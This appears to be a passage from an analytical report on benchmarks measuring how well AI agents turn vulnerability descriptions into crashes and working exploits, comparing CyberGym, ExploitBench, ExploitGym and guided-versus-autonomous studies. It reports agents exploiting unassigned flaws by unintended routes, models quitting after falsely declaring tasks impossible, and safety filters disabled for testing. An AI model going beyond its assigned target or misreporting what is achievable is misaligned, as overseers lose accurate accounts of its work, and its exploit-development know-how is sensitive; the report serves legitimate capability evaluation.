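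Adding the description at level 1 nearly tripled GPT-4.1's success rate, from 3.5% of the flaws at level 0 to about 9.4%. Wang and colleagues found that the crash record and the patch raised the rate considerably further. The description had a much smaller effect than in the experiment by Fang and colleagues. This may be partly because an agent can search the code of a level 0 target but can see only the pages of a live website. A description also does little to help an agent construct a valid file in a complicated format. Success was only around 10% on flaws whose known PoC was longer than 100 bytes, which make up about two thirds of the benchmark.

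The descriptions are short (a median of 24 words) but more informative than many CVE records. GPT-4.1 wrote them from the notes that programmers had attached to their fixes, and the researchers discarded flaws whose notes did not give an approximate location and cause, neither of which the CVE rules require. An agent's level 1 score is therefore likely to be higher than it would be with ordinary CVE texts.

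Testers disagree about which level is realistic. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) uses level 1 on the grounds that levels 2 and 3 leak parts of the solution. Level 1 suits the case of a developer who has received a bug report and needs to confirm it. Wang and colleagues defend level 3 as a model of an attacker who studies a new patch before everyone has installed it. For open-source software, such an attacker has the patch, so giving it to the agent is realistic.

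Scores at level 1 have risen quickly. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest score among models without extended reasoning, at 17.9%. GPT-5's score rose from 7.7% to 22.0% on a sample of 300 flaws when the researchers let it reason for longer. The o4-mini model scored only about 2.5%, partly because it often stopped to ask for confirmation when there was no user to answer. An automated message telling it to continue might have raised its score.

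By June 2026, the leaderboard at LLM Stats listed Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 83.1%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 81.8% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 78.8%. Tech Jack Solutions, another site that collects these scores, notes that the Mythos figure comes from Anthropic's own run, with one attempt at each of the 1,507 flaws. It lists Opus 4.8 at only 67%. The difference could come from a different harness or a different limit on reasoning. Because scores for the same model can vary this much, a gap of a few points between models is weak evidence that one is better.

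The rise from about 20% to over 80% is too large to be explained by differences like these alone. Some of it could come from memorized training data. Wang and colleagues found no significant difference between flaws published before and after each model's training data ended, but they made this comparison only for the models of 2025. Every flaw in CyberGym was public by April 2025, so the training data of newer models may include the fixes and even the PoCs.

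A high score is also weak evidence that a model can do the work that follows a crash. Anthropic reports that every model tested could trigger the browser flaws in Lee and Brumley's benchmark, but only models since Claude Opus 4.6 got further. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a score of 100% on the same flaws for that newer model. Shi, Rheem and colleagues' (2026) follow-up to CyberGym, *CyberGym-E2E*, adds finding and fixing flaws, but its attack task is still to write a PoC.

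### A vendor's test of an open-weight model

Anyday Security, a company that offers exploits, says in *“No Public PoC” Is Dead* (November 2026) that it gave GLM-5.3 hundreds of patched flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers and the Windows and Linux kernels, the core programs of those operating systems. GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. It had the public advisory and the patch for each flaw, but no existing exploit.

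Anyday Security says that the model "exploited" more than 200 of the flaws, by which it means reaching at least a reproducible crash, so the count mixes PoCs with working exploits. The company does not give the number of working exploits or the exact number of flaws it tried, so readers cannot calculate a success rate for either PoCs or working exploits. It also says that 80% of the working exploits had no public counterpart, at a median cost of $25.42, but without the total number of working exploits, that 80% could be a handful or more than a hundred.

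The one case the post describes in detail is more informative. GLM-5.3 reproduced a memory flaw in the Linux kernel's networking code, and a tool that detects memory errors confirmed it. The company says "our pipeline" then gained administrator-level control of the machine, in a run that cost $48.65. If this is accurate, it is a working exploit of a difficult kind, made with a model whose developer cannot withdraw it or monitor its use. But the post does not explain what the pipeline contributed. It could have supplied anything from a place to run code to detailed instructions for exploiting kernels. If it supplied such instructions, the result would be weaker evidence of the model's own ability.

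The claim is plausible because scores have risen quickly elsewhere, but so far its only source is a vendor that benefits from alarm about missing exploits. The company gives verified defenders access to the exploits, so those defenders could check them.

### What the agents had besides the description

People often quote these results together as evidence of what models can do "from a CVE". The table starts with the tests that supplied the least information.

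| Test | What the agent had besides a description | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | A running web application | Any of eight harmful results | 13% or 25%, best of five |
| Fang and colleagues | The vulnerable software and web search | The attack worked, in a researcher's judgement | 87%, best of five; 40% per attempt |
| CVE-GENIE, reduced information | Source code | The effect in the CVE record | 9 of 15 easier flaws, up to three runs |
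| CyberGym, level 1 | Source code and a compiled program | A crash | About 9% for GPT-4.1, 83% for Claude Mythos Preview |
| CVE-GENIE, full information | Source code, plus any available patch, advisory and PoC | The effect in the CVE record | 428 of 841, up to three runs |
| Lotfi and colleagues | Web search, often including a PoC | The effect in the CVE record | 71 of 102, with human help on 11 |
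| Anyday Security | Advisory and patch | At least a crash | Over 200, out of an undisclosed total |

Only Zhu and colleagues come close to testing agents on a description alone, since their agents had to learn everything else by probing the application. Fang and colleagues didn't supply source code or a patch either, but their agent could have found both through web search. Zhu and colleagues used a model from 2024 and Fang and colleagues used an older one, so their success rates are too old to show what a current agent would do. The high scores of 2026 come from a test that gives agents the source code and only requires them to cause a crash.

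Real attackers also have the source code and patches when the target is open-source software. For a commercial product whose source code is secret, they start with only the advisory and a compiled program, so a score earned with source code is probably too high.

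## Browser and kernel exploits, with and without automated prompts to continue

A model that scores above 80% on CyberGym can crash most of the benchmark's programs when it has their source code. Two benchmarks from May 2026 test what a model can do after causing a crash. ExploitBench, by Lee and Brumley, uses Chrome's V8 engine. ExploitGym covers V8, the Linux kernel and ordinary applications.

Besides a description of the vulnerability, ExploitBench gives the model the patch diff, and ExploitGym gives it an input that already triggers the flaw, so they can't show how far a model would get from the text of a CVE record alone. They do show whether models can build the kinds of exploit that take human experts weeks, and ExploitBench also measures what happens when the harness prompts a model to continue.

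### Forty-one V8 bugs

Lee and Brumley collected 41 V8 bugs that Google had already patched. V8 is a hard target, and Google pays $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for one of these bugs against the deployed version.

For each bug, the model gets an identifier, a short description, the patch diff, the source code, debugging tools and compiled copies of the vulnerable and fixed versions. It doesn't get a PoC, but many of the patches include a test that triggers the bug, so much of the work for the lowest tiers is often already done.

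The vulnerable copy of V8 is a standard release with its defences switched on, including the sandbox, and runs by itself rather than inside a browser. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) compares code execution in V8 to taking control of a whole browser tab. An attacker who wanted to control the rest of the computer would usually need another exploit.

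A run lasts up to 300 turns, where a turn is one round of reasoning and one tool call. Lee and Brumley limited turns instead of time or money because AI companies differ so much in speed and price. Each model had three runs per bug, and the main score uses the best result of the three for each ability.

To earn credit for ACE, an exploit has to make the operating system store a random text, which web code can't ordinarily do. As with a memory read, it has to pass three rounds, each with a new random text and a different arrangement of memory. In the runs without nudges, 429 submissions contained fixed memory addresses, and none earned credit. An exploit that passes is therefore reliable on that exact copy of V8, but it might fail on a slightly different version. The benchmark also doesn't require hiding the attack or keeping access afterwards.

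Without nudges, Claude Mythos Preview reached ACE on 18 of the 41 bugs (44%). Anthropic had given only selected organisations access to this model, and none of the eight publicly available models reached ACE under the same conditions. GPT-5.5 came closest, as it could redirect the program on one bug but not run its own code. On the bugs it solved, Mythos Preview typically succeeded in two of three runs, usually between turns 110 and 200.

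The public models made the most progress on bugs in WebAssembly, a format for running compiled code in web pages. The code involved is fairly self-contained, so a model can follow it from start to finish. Bugs in the compiler that speeds up JavaScript were much harder for them, because such a bug may appear only when several optimisations happen in a particular order. Mythos Preview solved bugs of both kinds.

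Some of these bugs have published exploits, which a model may have seen in training. Lee and Brumley argue that their grader gives no credit for copying, since an address taken from a published write-up would fail when the memory layout changed. This rules out only careless copying, because a good published exploit calculates its addresses as it runs. Better evidence comes from CVE-2023-6702, a bug whose public exploits worked only some of the time. Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that worked almost every time, using a plan that Lee and an earlier exploit's author had privately discussed and dismissed as too complex. In this case at least, the model seems to have done more than recall a published exploit.

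The two accounts disagree about who ran the tests. Lee and Brumley's preprint says that Anthropic supplied credits but was not involved in the measurements. According to Cheng and colleagues, Anthropic ran all the Claude models itself and passed the results and transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified them. The automatic grading makes it hard for a developer to inflate a score, but the tests of the Claude models were less independent than the preprint suggests.

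### What the nudges changed

Lee and Brumley ran every model again with their three automated nudges (to submit, to consolidate and to continue). Every run's initial instructions already told the model not to give up, so the comparison measures the effect of reminders during the run.

The table gives the number of bugs, out of 41, on which each model reached a given tier, first without nudges and then with them.

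| Model | Triggered the bug | Built a primitive inside the sandbox | Got past the sandbox | ACE | Mean cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 → 38 | 35 → 37 | 21 → 27 | 18 → 16 | $204 → $299 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 → 32 | 13 → 22 | 2 → 1 | 0 → 0 | $51 → $67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 → 11 | 16 → 8 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | $28 → $20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 → 27 | 12 → 12 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0 | $30 → $46 |
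| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 → 21 | 10 → 9 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | $35 → $53 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 → 21 | 0 → 3 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | $5 → $7 |
| GLM 5.1 | 13 → 16 | 3 → 3 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | $6 → $7 |

GPT-5.5 gained the most from automated prompts to continue. With them, it built primitives on 22 bugs instead of 13, although the prompts didn't help it get past the sandbox. Kimi K2.6 built primitives on three bugs with the prompts and none without them.

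Gemini 3.1 Pro's results fell by half with nudges, but the nudges may not be the cause. Its nudged runs had about three times as many failed calls to Google's service, and those failures ended runs early. On the leaderboard, its nudged runs show no abilities for 11 bugs, compared with one bug for the runs without nudges. A run that ends before the model reaches the patched code provides little evidence of how the model responds to nudges.

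With nudges, Mythos Preview got past the sandbox on more bugs but reached ACE on fewer, 16 instead of 18. That drop is too small to need an explanation, as the results for individual bugs show. If it does have a cause, it may be the nudge to consolidate at turn 225, which could help a model secure a partial exploit at the expense of a complete one.

Lee and Brumley's *Real exploitation is a ladder*, on the benchmark's website, lists the highest tier that each model reached on each bug. Mythos Preview reached the top tier on 13 bugs both with and without nudges, on 5 only without them, and on 3 only with them. The total of 21 matches Anthropic's figure for the two sets of runs combined.

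| | Solved with nudges | Not solved with nudges |
|---|---|---|
| **Solved without nudges** | 13 | 5 |
| **Not solved without nudges** | 3 | 20 |

Only the eight bugs that Mythos Preview solved in one set of runs but not the other can show whether nudges had an effect. If nudges made no difference, each of the eight would be equally likely to be solved only with nudges or only without them, and a split at least as uneven as 5 to 3 would occur about 73% of the time. The model often fails one run in three on a bug it can solve, so some bugs would be solved in only one set even if Lee and Brumley had repeated the same test. The results are consistent with no effect on ACE, or with a modest effect in either direction.

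The combined figure of 21 comes from six runs of Mythos Preview on each bug, three with nudges and three without, while the 18 and the 16 each come from three runs. Three more runs of either kind would have produced some of the increase, so nudges should not be credited with raising the total from 18 to 21.

Nudges made the runs more expensive because a model that would have stopped kept working. According to the website, Mythos Preview's runs cost $25,083 in total without nudges and $36,428 with them, or about $1,400 and $2,300 per solved bug, respectively. These amounts include failed runs and bugs the model never solved. For the bugs it solved, a typical run cost about $220. All the Mythos Preview costs are estimates, since Lee and Brumley were not paying a normal commercial price. Even so, $1,400 is well under the $10,000 that Google offers for such an exploit.

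### Who sent the nudges

The harness sent the nudges according to fixed rules, and Lee and Brumley state on the website that there was "no human in the loop". They contained no information about the bug or how to exploit it. *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*, an article on the technology news site The Decoder, wrongly described the nudges as "occasional human hints" and called the runs without them "fully autonomous".

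The mistake makes a comparison between two automatic tests look like a comparison between guided and unguided work. A reader of the article could conclude that Mythos Preview needed an expert to solve 21 bugs, and that the expert's help added very little, since the model's average score was 9.90 abilities with the hints and 9.55 without. No expert took part, so the benchmark provides no evidence about what one would add. The article also attributes all 21 bugs to the nudged runs, which solved only 16 of them.

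### GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's own tool

In their third set of runs, Lee and Brumley replaced their own simple harness with Codex, OpenAI's tool for programming with its models, but only for GPT-5.5. Codex manages the model's history and supplies its own instructions, so the comparison shows whether a model performs better with its own company's software.

The clearest benefit of Codex was its lower cost, which averaged about $10 per run, against $51 in the plain harness. GPT-5.5 also built primitives on 20 bugs in Codex, up from 13, and reached ACE on one bug in a run that cost $17.80. This was the bug on which it had come closest in the plain harness, where it nearly completed the exploit.

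The preprint, dated 15 May, therefore credits GPT-5.5 with ACE on one bug. By 18 May, Lee and Brumley's leaderboard credited it with two, as did Bugcrowd, the security company where Brumley also works. GPT-5.5 achieved ACE on the second bug while running in Codex with nudges, a combination missing from the preprint. The leaderboard's top tier includes redirecting the program as well as ACE, so GPT-5.5 also has a top-tier result in the plain harness, although it never ran its own code there.

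| GPT-5.5's harness | Primitives or better | Past the sandbox | ACE | Mean cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| Plain, with nudges | 22 | 1 | 0 | $67 |
| Codex | 20 | 1 | 1 | $10 |
| Codex, with nudges | 32 | 10 | 2 | $25 |

The last two rows show the largest effect of nudging in the benchmark. GPT-5.5 got past the sandbox on 10 bugs with nudges and on 1 without. In Codex, GPT-5.5 tended to stop on its own well before the turn limit, which partly explains why Codex was cheap and also left more unused turns for the model to use when nudged. The later leaderboard results for GPT-5.5 are hard to reconcile with Lee and Brumley's conclusion in the preprint that nudges save effort but don't determine which abilities a model can reach.

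Bugcrowd's article, by contrast, overstates the success rate. It says GPT-5.5 bypassed the sandbox on around 50% of the bugs, but the best leaderboard result is 10 of 41, or 24%.

GPT-5.5 in Codex cost roughly $1,300 per working exploit without nudges, when it solved one bug, and $1,500 with them, when it solved two. Mythos Preview cost about the same per exploit without nudges. GPT-5.5 had so few successes that one more or one fewer would change its figures substantially, but Mythos Preview clearly solved many more bugs.

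Newer models have since overtaken both. LLM Stats listed Claude Fable 5 at 78% in June 2026, and OpenAI later reported 100% for GPT-6 Astra. Both figures come from the models' developers. LLM Stats defines the score as the share of challenges solved, but the leaderboard's percentage is a share of abilities. Mythos Preview has 69% there with nudges, although it reached ACE on only 39% of the bugs in those runs. Claude Fable 5's lead over Mythos Preview is therefore moderate if its 78% is also a share of abilities, but if it reached ACE on 78% of the bugs, that is twice Mythos Preview's rate.

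A score of 100% would mean ACE on every bug under either definition, including one bug on which none of Mythos Preview's six runs got further than reaching the patched code. If OpenAI's figure is correct, ExploitBench can no longer measure differences between the strongest models, and the results from May are mainly useful as evidence about harnesses and nudges.

### Continuing for two thousand turns

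Lee and Brumley argued that the public models stalled because their reasoning was limited, and that more turns would not have helped much, since most of the stalled runs still had turns left. The unused turns are ambiguous evidence, though, because a model that stops at turn 150 may have tried everything it could or may simply tend to stop early.

*Stopping Is Not the Limit* (Kang, Gwon and Park, 2026) tested this in November by raising the limit to 2,000 turns. It used two open-weight models newer than those in the original benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 and MiMo-V2.6-Pro. In one condition, a run ended when the model stopped. In the other, the harness sent a message telling it to continue, and had it summarise its work whenever the history grew too long.

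When allowed to stop, DeepSeek did so in 97% of its runs and MiMo in 93%, long before turn 2,000. Automated prompts to continue raised DeepSeek's average from 3.07 abilities to 4.90 and MiMo's from 3.02 to 5.39. MiMo's averages are less certain because they rest on one run per bug, compared with three for DeepSeek.

Only the continued runs used summaries, so the reminders were not the only difference between the two conditions. Kang and colleagues therefore also looked at what the model did within individual runs after it first tried to stop. In 46% of such runs with DeepSeek and 54% with MiMo, the model went on to demonstrate at least one more ability, which is good evidence that the first attempt to stop often comes too early.

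But the gains shrank quickly. DeepSeek added an average of 1.57 abilities between turns 101 and 200, but only 0.04 between turns 501 and 600. By then, it was trying again to stop in 42% of its turns. These results partly support Lee and Brumley. Some of the apparent limit was the model's tendency to quit, but after the first few hundred turns, telling it to continue achieved very little.

In 83% of DeepSeek's runs and 49% of MiMo's, the model also wrote in at least one of its own summaries that some ability was impossible to achieve on the bug. In 43 cases with DeepSeek and 18 with MiMo, the model later demonstrated an ability it had called impossible.

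After such a verdict, DeepSeek achieved the ability in 11% of cases, compared with 22% in runs on the same bug without one. For MiMo, the rates were 14% and 29%. The comparison is uneven because a run in the first group had already failed to achieve the ability for some time, while a run in the second could have achieved it at any point. The pessimistic verdict may hinder the model, or it may just be an accurate sign that the run is going badly.

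Kang and colleagues then tried a harness that gives the model a fresh start when it keeps stopping, and treats its claims of impossibility as unproven. On the 21 bugs that Mythos Preview had solved, the average rose from 5.95 abilities with ordinary continuation to 6.65 with the new harness for DeepSeek, and from 6.38 to 7.62 for MiMo. DeepSeek reached ACE on 2 of these bugs and MiMo on 5, whereas neither had reached it on any when allowed to stop. But when the harness had DeepSeek summarise its work much more often, the new method did slightly worse than ordinary continuation.

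On the same 21 bugs, MiMo demonstrated 67.0% of the abilities in at least one of three runs, compared with 58.6% for GPT-5.5 in Lee and Brumley's nudged runs. MiMo had up to 2,000 turns and a harness designed to keep it working, while GPT-5.5 had 300 turns, so the gap doesn't show that MiMo is the better model. MiMo scored 53.3% with ordinary continuation, below GPT-5.5, and 32.4% when free to stop. These results are better evidence of how much the harness matters, since MiMo's score doubled without any change to the model.

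The cost of these runs is perhaps more worrying than the ranking. A DeepSeek run with the new harness cost $2.82 and a MiMo run $14.56. Including all the failed runs on the 21 bugs, the cost per solved bug was about $90 for DeepSeek and $180 for MiMo. Lee and Brumley estimate that Mythos Preview's runs without nudges on the same bugs cost more than $600 each. The open-weight models solved far fewer bugs, but they cost much less per solved bug.

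### Nearly nine hundred tasks with a crash supplied

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 tasks based on real flaws: 520 in ordinary applications and code libraries, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent gets the source code, a compiled program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. By default, it doesn't get the patch.

ExploitGym starts roughly where CyberGym ends, with an input that triggers the vulnerability. The agent has two hours and one attempt to turn that input into an exploit that runs unauthorized code. To prove this, it must retrieve a secret from a part of the system it couldn't otherwise reach. The setup is nearly the reverse of ExploitBench, where the model gets the patch but no triggering input.

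The standard test switches off several defences that real systems use. In V8, these include the sandbox, which stopped nearly every public model in Lee and Brumley's test. A success in the standard test therefore shows that a model can build an exploit, but not that the exploit would work against an up-to-date browser.

Wang and colleagues tested each model in a tool such as Claude Code or Codex, with safety filters switched off by arrangement with the developers. The success counts below include only exploits that used the intended flaw.

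| Model | Applications (of 520) | V8 (of 185) | Linux kernel (of 193) | Total (of 898) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks, or 17%. Some of the failures were probably unavoidable, because a flaw that can crash a program doesn't always let an attacker run code, and not every task has a known exploit. The model's success rate on solvable tasks is therefore probably higher than 17%, but there is no way to tell how much higher.

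With its sandbox switched off, V8 seems to have been no harder to exploit than ordinary applications for the three best models. There were fewer V8 tasks to solve, but Mythos Preview solved 21% of the tasks in both groups, and GPT-5.5 solved 14% of the application tasks and 15% of the V8 tasks. Wang and colleagues describe the V8 tasks as substantially harder, but the percentages for these three models don't support that.

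The kernel was harder for most of the models. Many programs share the kernel's memory, which makes its layout difficult to predict, and some kernel flaws appear only when two operations happen at exactly the right moment. A failed attempt often crashes the whole machine and leaves little information about what went wrong, so testing and revising helps much less. But GPT-5.5 solved 22 kernel tasks, almost twice as many as Mythos Preview, although it solved fewer tasks overall.

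GPT-5.5 cost an average of $35 per task, or about $260 per success counting failures. This is much cheaper than its exploits in ExploitBench, as expected, since the defences here were off and the model was given a triggering input.

### Exploits that used a different flaw

Agents often retrieved the secret through a flaw other than the one supplied. Mythos Preview did this in 69 of the 226 tasks where it retrieved the secret, and GPT-5.5 in 90 of 210. Usually, the agent had noticed a more useful flaw in nearby code while studying the first. Sometimes it decided that the original flaw was impossible to exploit and searched the program for new ones.

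For somebody worried about attacks, these are real successes, and counting them nearly closes the gap between the two models. But including them would be misleading in a study of whether a model can exploit a particular known flaw, so Wang and colleagues excluded them from the main score. The same rule would have excluded AutoGPT's success in CVE-Bench, where it broke into a payroll application by an unintended route.

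ExploitGym uses language models to judge which flaw an exploit used. For most runs, Wang and colleagues used one judge from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, and had people settle disagreements. In a check of 58 exploits against human experts, the OpenAI judge made no mistakes, while the Anthropic judge twice approved an exploit that had used the wrong flaw. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 itself, and only the Anthropic judge assessed those runs. Mythos Preview's count of 157 may therefore include a few exploits that the OpenAI judge would have rejected, though removing them probably wouldn't put it behind GPT-5.5.

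Wang and colleagues report that Mythos Preview also had an extra file of instructions, whereas Cheng and colleagues write that all models had identical prompts. It is hard to know how much the file contributed, but the 157 is a result for the model with those instructions, just as GPT-5.5's ExploitBench results depend on Codex.

### With the defences back on

Wang and colleagues enabled the standard defences and reran the tasks on which each model had succeeded. Mythos Preview succeeded again on 45 of its 157 tasks (25 in applications, 17 in V8 and 3 in the kernel), GPT-5.5 on 21 of its 120, and GPT-5.4 on 3 of its 54. The other models succeeded on none.

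These results probably overstate how much the defences help. Wang and colleagues compared one success without the defences to one repeat with them, and an agent may fail a task it has solved before even if nothing has changed. Mythos Preview failed to repeat 112 tasks, and it would likely have failed some of them with the defences off too. But the drop is far too large for luck to explain most of it, particularly for GPT-5.4.

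GPT-5.4 built one of its exploits from a five-line input for a V8 bug. The input crashed a special developer version of V8 but produced only a harmless error message in the ordinary version. GPT-5.4 worked out what the error and the crash had in common, found a variant that misread memory in the ordinary version, and built on it until it could run its own code. The exploit stopped working when the researchers restored the defences.

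With the defences on, Mythos Preview solved 18 of 41 V8 bugs (44%) in ExploitBench and 17 of 185 (9%) in ExploitGym. Neither percentage is a general success rate for V8 flaws, because the test conditions and the bugs differed. Conditions were more favourable in ExploitBench, where the model had three runs per bug instead of one, was given the patch, and could check with the grader at any point which abilities it had demonstrated. ExploitBench also drew on a list of bugs of known interest to exploit writers, while many of ExploitGym's V8 flaws came from automated testing, which finds large numbers of crashes that may be of no use to an attacker.

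### Time limits and giving up

The two-hour limit also reduced the number of tasks Mythos Preview solved. When Wang and colleagues allowed six hours, it kept solving new tasks until near the end. Claude Opus 4.6, the weaker model, solved about 15 tasks in the first half hour and almost none in the remaining five and a half hours. More time barely helped it, which fits Lee and Brumley's view that some limits lie in the model's reasoning.

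Other models stopped before their time ran out. Claude Opus 4.7 spent an average of 14 minutes on each task, compared with 67 for the older Opus 4.6, and solved 7 tasks, fewer than half as many. In the transcripts, it and Gemini 3.1 Pro often gave up after deciding that a flaw was impossible to exploit. ExploitGym had no automated prompts telling models to continue, so a low score could reflect a lack of persistence as much as a lack of skill.

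The ExploitBench results suggest that a lack of persistence was only part of Opus 4.7's problem. Prompts to continue raised its spending by about half, but it still built primitives on the same number of bugs and got past the sandbox on just one. Three hundred turns may have been too few to show the full benefit. Nobody has run Opus 4.7 for 2,000 turns, and the two models that Kang and colleagues tested gained from continuing even when they had written in their summaries that nothing was left to find.

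## Experiments that compare guided and unguided models

A person can read the model's latest result, notice that it has misunderstood the target, and tell it what to try next, whereas an automated prompt to continue is the same whatever the model has just done. Experiments that vary this human guidance differ in how much they find it helps, largely because each tested a different kind of help.

### Guided and autonomous attacks on live targets

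The most recent comparison is the *LLM Exploit Generation Guide 2.0* (2026) from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit organisation. It compares human-guided and autonomous attacks on live targets. According to its summary, both approaches reduced the expertise needed for an attack, but neither eliminated it. The autonomous agents often repeated themselves and generated a lot of noticeable activity, while human-guided attacks could be quieter.

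The report examines success, human effort and cost, but its summary gives no figures for them, so it doesn't show whether guidance raised the success rate or how much of a person's time the guidance took. "Live" could also mean anything from a running copy in a laboratory to a system in daily use.

The finding about expertise could mean different things. Someone running an autonomous agent still has to choose a target, set up the agent and recognise a false claim of success, none of which requires knowing how to write an exploit. If this was the expertise still needed, the agents mainly needed a competent operator. If people had to explain the flaw or correct the exploit, the models were much further from working alone.

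Most benchmarks ignore this difference in noise. An agent attacking a private copy can send thousands of failed requests without risk, but on a guarded network each one may raise an alarm. A person could therefore make the difference between success and failure by stopping the agent after a few failed requests, without supplying any knowledge of exploitation. A benchmark without defenders would not measure this benefit. However, the summary's claim is only that guided attacks *could* be quieter, which may describe a careful operator better than a typical one.

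OWASP's *LLM Exploit Generation v1.0* (2025) describes the project's first, simpler test, which gave GPT-4o and Claude five hacking tasks in Juice Shop, a web shop that OWASP deliberately fills with flaws for training. Local models from DeepSeek failed the preliminary tasks. The initiative behind both reports, OWASP's *AI Threat Intelligence and Response*, aims to study exploits for newly disclosed vulnerabilities. Juice Shop represents these poorly because people have published solutions to its exercises for years. The later report's live targets are probably closer to that aim, but because the targets differ, comparing the two reports can't show whether models now need less guidance.

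*Benchmarking Self Hosted LLMs for Offensive Security*, by the security consultancy TrustedSec, describes another test on Juice Shop. The firm gave a locally run model only an address and a goal for some challenges, and step-by-step instructions for others. Because the amount of help changed along with the challenge, a higher score on the challenges with instructions could mean only that those challenges were easier. To measure the effect of help, a tester has to run the same tasks with and without it.

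### A person who sets one goal at a time

Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues (2024), in *AutoPenBench*, ran the same tasks with and without human guidance. Their benchmark covers penetration testing, which means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. In each of its 33 targets, the agent must retrieve a hidden text. Twenty-two targets are exercises like those in university security courses. The other 11 contain real vulnerabilities with CVE records from 2014 to 2024, including Heartbleed and Log4Shell.

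Both versions of the agent used GPT-4o and controlled a Linux workstation with the usual attack tools. Each could take up to 30 steps on an exercise and 60 on a real vulnerability. The autonomous version received the whole goal at the start and worked until it retrieved the secret or ran out of steps.

In the assisted version, a person gave the agent one small goal, such as identifying the target. The agent worked on it alone until it judged the goal complete or reached a limit, then wrote a report. The harness cleared everything except this report from the agent's memory. The person then read the report and set the next goal.

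| Tasks | Autonomous | With a person setting goals |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Web security | 2 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Network security | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Cryptography | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Real vulnerabilities | 1 of 11 | 8 of 11 |
| All | 7 of 33 (21%) | 21 of 33 (64%) |

The agent solved three times as many tasks with help, and the gain was largest on real vulnerabilities. Eleven tasks are too few to estimate success rates precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from almost zero to 41% for the autonomous agent and from 39% to 94% for the assisted one. But if help made no difference, a gap of seven tasks out of 11 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time.

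Part of the gain came from identifying the target. The autonomous agent found every machine on the network but identified the target application in only 6 of the 11 real cases. In five of those six, it then picked the right exploit. It tended to rely on a network scanner's summary when it should have looked at the application itself. The assisted agent identified the vulnerability in all 11 cases.

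Better identification can't explain the whole improvement, though. The autonomous agent correctly identified five vulnerabilities but succeeded on only one of them. At that rate, identifying all 11 would have produced about two successes, but the assisted agent had eight. The person must also have helped, directly or indirectly, after the agent knew what to attack. This help likely included correcting the exploit's options, which the autonomous agent often set incorrectly, since a person could catch that mistake by reading the agent's report.

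Gioacchini and colleagues print example messages from one of the simpler exercises, and these mix different kinds of help. One tells the agent to keep looking for a weakness, which is operational guidance. A later one tells the agent to correct a mistake in how it used a particular program. This is technical guidance, because it confirms that the agent has found the right weakness and is only exploiting it incorrectly.

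The goals in this example also follow the stages that the researchers used to score progress. Someone who knows the solution can easily divide a task into these stages, but someone attacking an unfamiliar system would have to work them out during the attack. The benchmark therefore probably measures the value of help from a well-informed guide, and a novice might add much less.

Some of the gain may not have required a person. Gioacchini and colleagues credit clearing the agent's memory as well as setting smaller goals, since a long history of failed commands can distract a model. The harness Kang and colleagues used two years later cleared memory automatically. But the experiment compared only two complete agents, so it can't separate the effect of clearing memory from the effect of the person's messages. Extra time is a less likely explanation, since the assisted agent also had a step limit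 and reached it on one vulnerability.

Help was less useful when the agent lacked a skill. In one web exercise, the assisted agent found the right place to attack but kept trying the wrong type of attack. In cryptography, the autonomous agent had already identified the weak algorithms, so help in finding them added little. The assisted agent solved only one of the four exercises.

The experiment is weak evidence on whether a model can write an exploit from a description, because Gioacchini and colleagues included only vulnerabilities with a ready-made exploit in Metasploit. The agent could choose and configure an exploit without writing one, so the rise from 9% to 73% mostly reflects improvement in finding and using existing tools. Both rates also come from a 2024 model, and current models would likely need less of this help.

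### Guiding questions written in advance

In *Cybench*, Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) tested a form of guidance that needs no person during the run. They collected 40 puzzles from four professional-level hacking competitions. In each puzzle, the agent has to find a secret text, as in AutoPenBench. For each one, they wrote a series of questions that lead toward the solution.

In the unguided mode, the agent received the goal and any files, and had 15 steps. In the guided mode, it had to answer a series of questions in order, with up to five steps and one answer per question. The answer to the last question was the secret, so the final results of the two modes were comparable.

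One puzzle involved a website that asks visitors for one-time passwords. The questions were which file contained the login details, which file contained the flaw that let a visitor bypass the passwords, and what the flaw was. The harness delivered the same questions automatically in every run, but they were still technical guidance because they revealed that the flaw existed and that it mattered.

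Guidance had a small effect. Across eight models with one attempt per puzzle, total successes rose from 31 to 35 out of a possible 320. Four models improved, three got worse and one stayed the same. Most of these changes were only one or two puzzles, which could easily be luck.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the two strongest models three times per puzzle and counted the best result. The table gives the number of puzzles solved, out of 40, in the basic harness.

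| Model | One attempt, unguided | One attempt, with questions | Best of three, unguided | Best of three, with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

GPT-4o solved two more puzzles with the questions, and also two more when it had three attempts without them. If the researchers had compared one unguided attempt with three guided ones, they would have found a gain of four puzzles, half of it from the extra attempts. A person who guides a model often restarts it as well, so researchers can easily make this mistake in experiments with human help.

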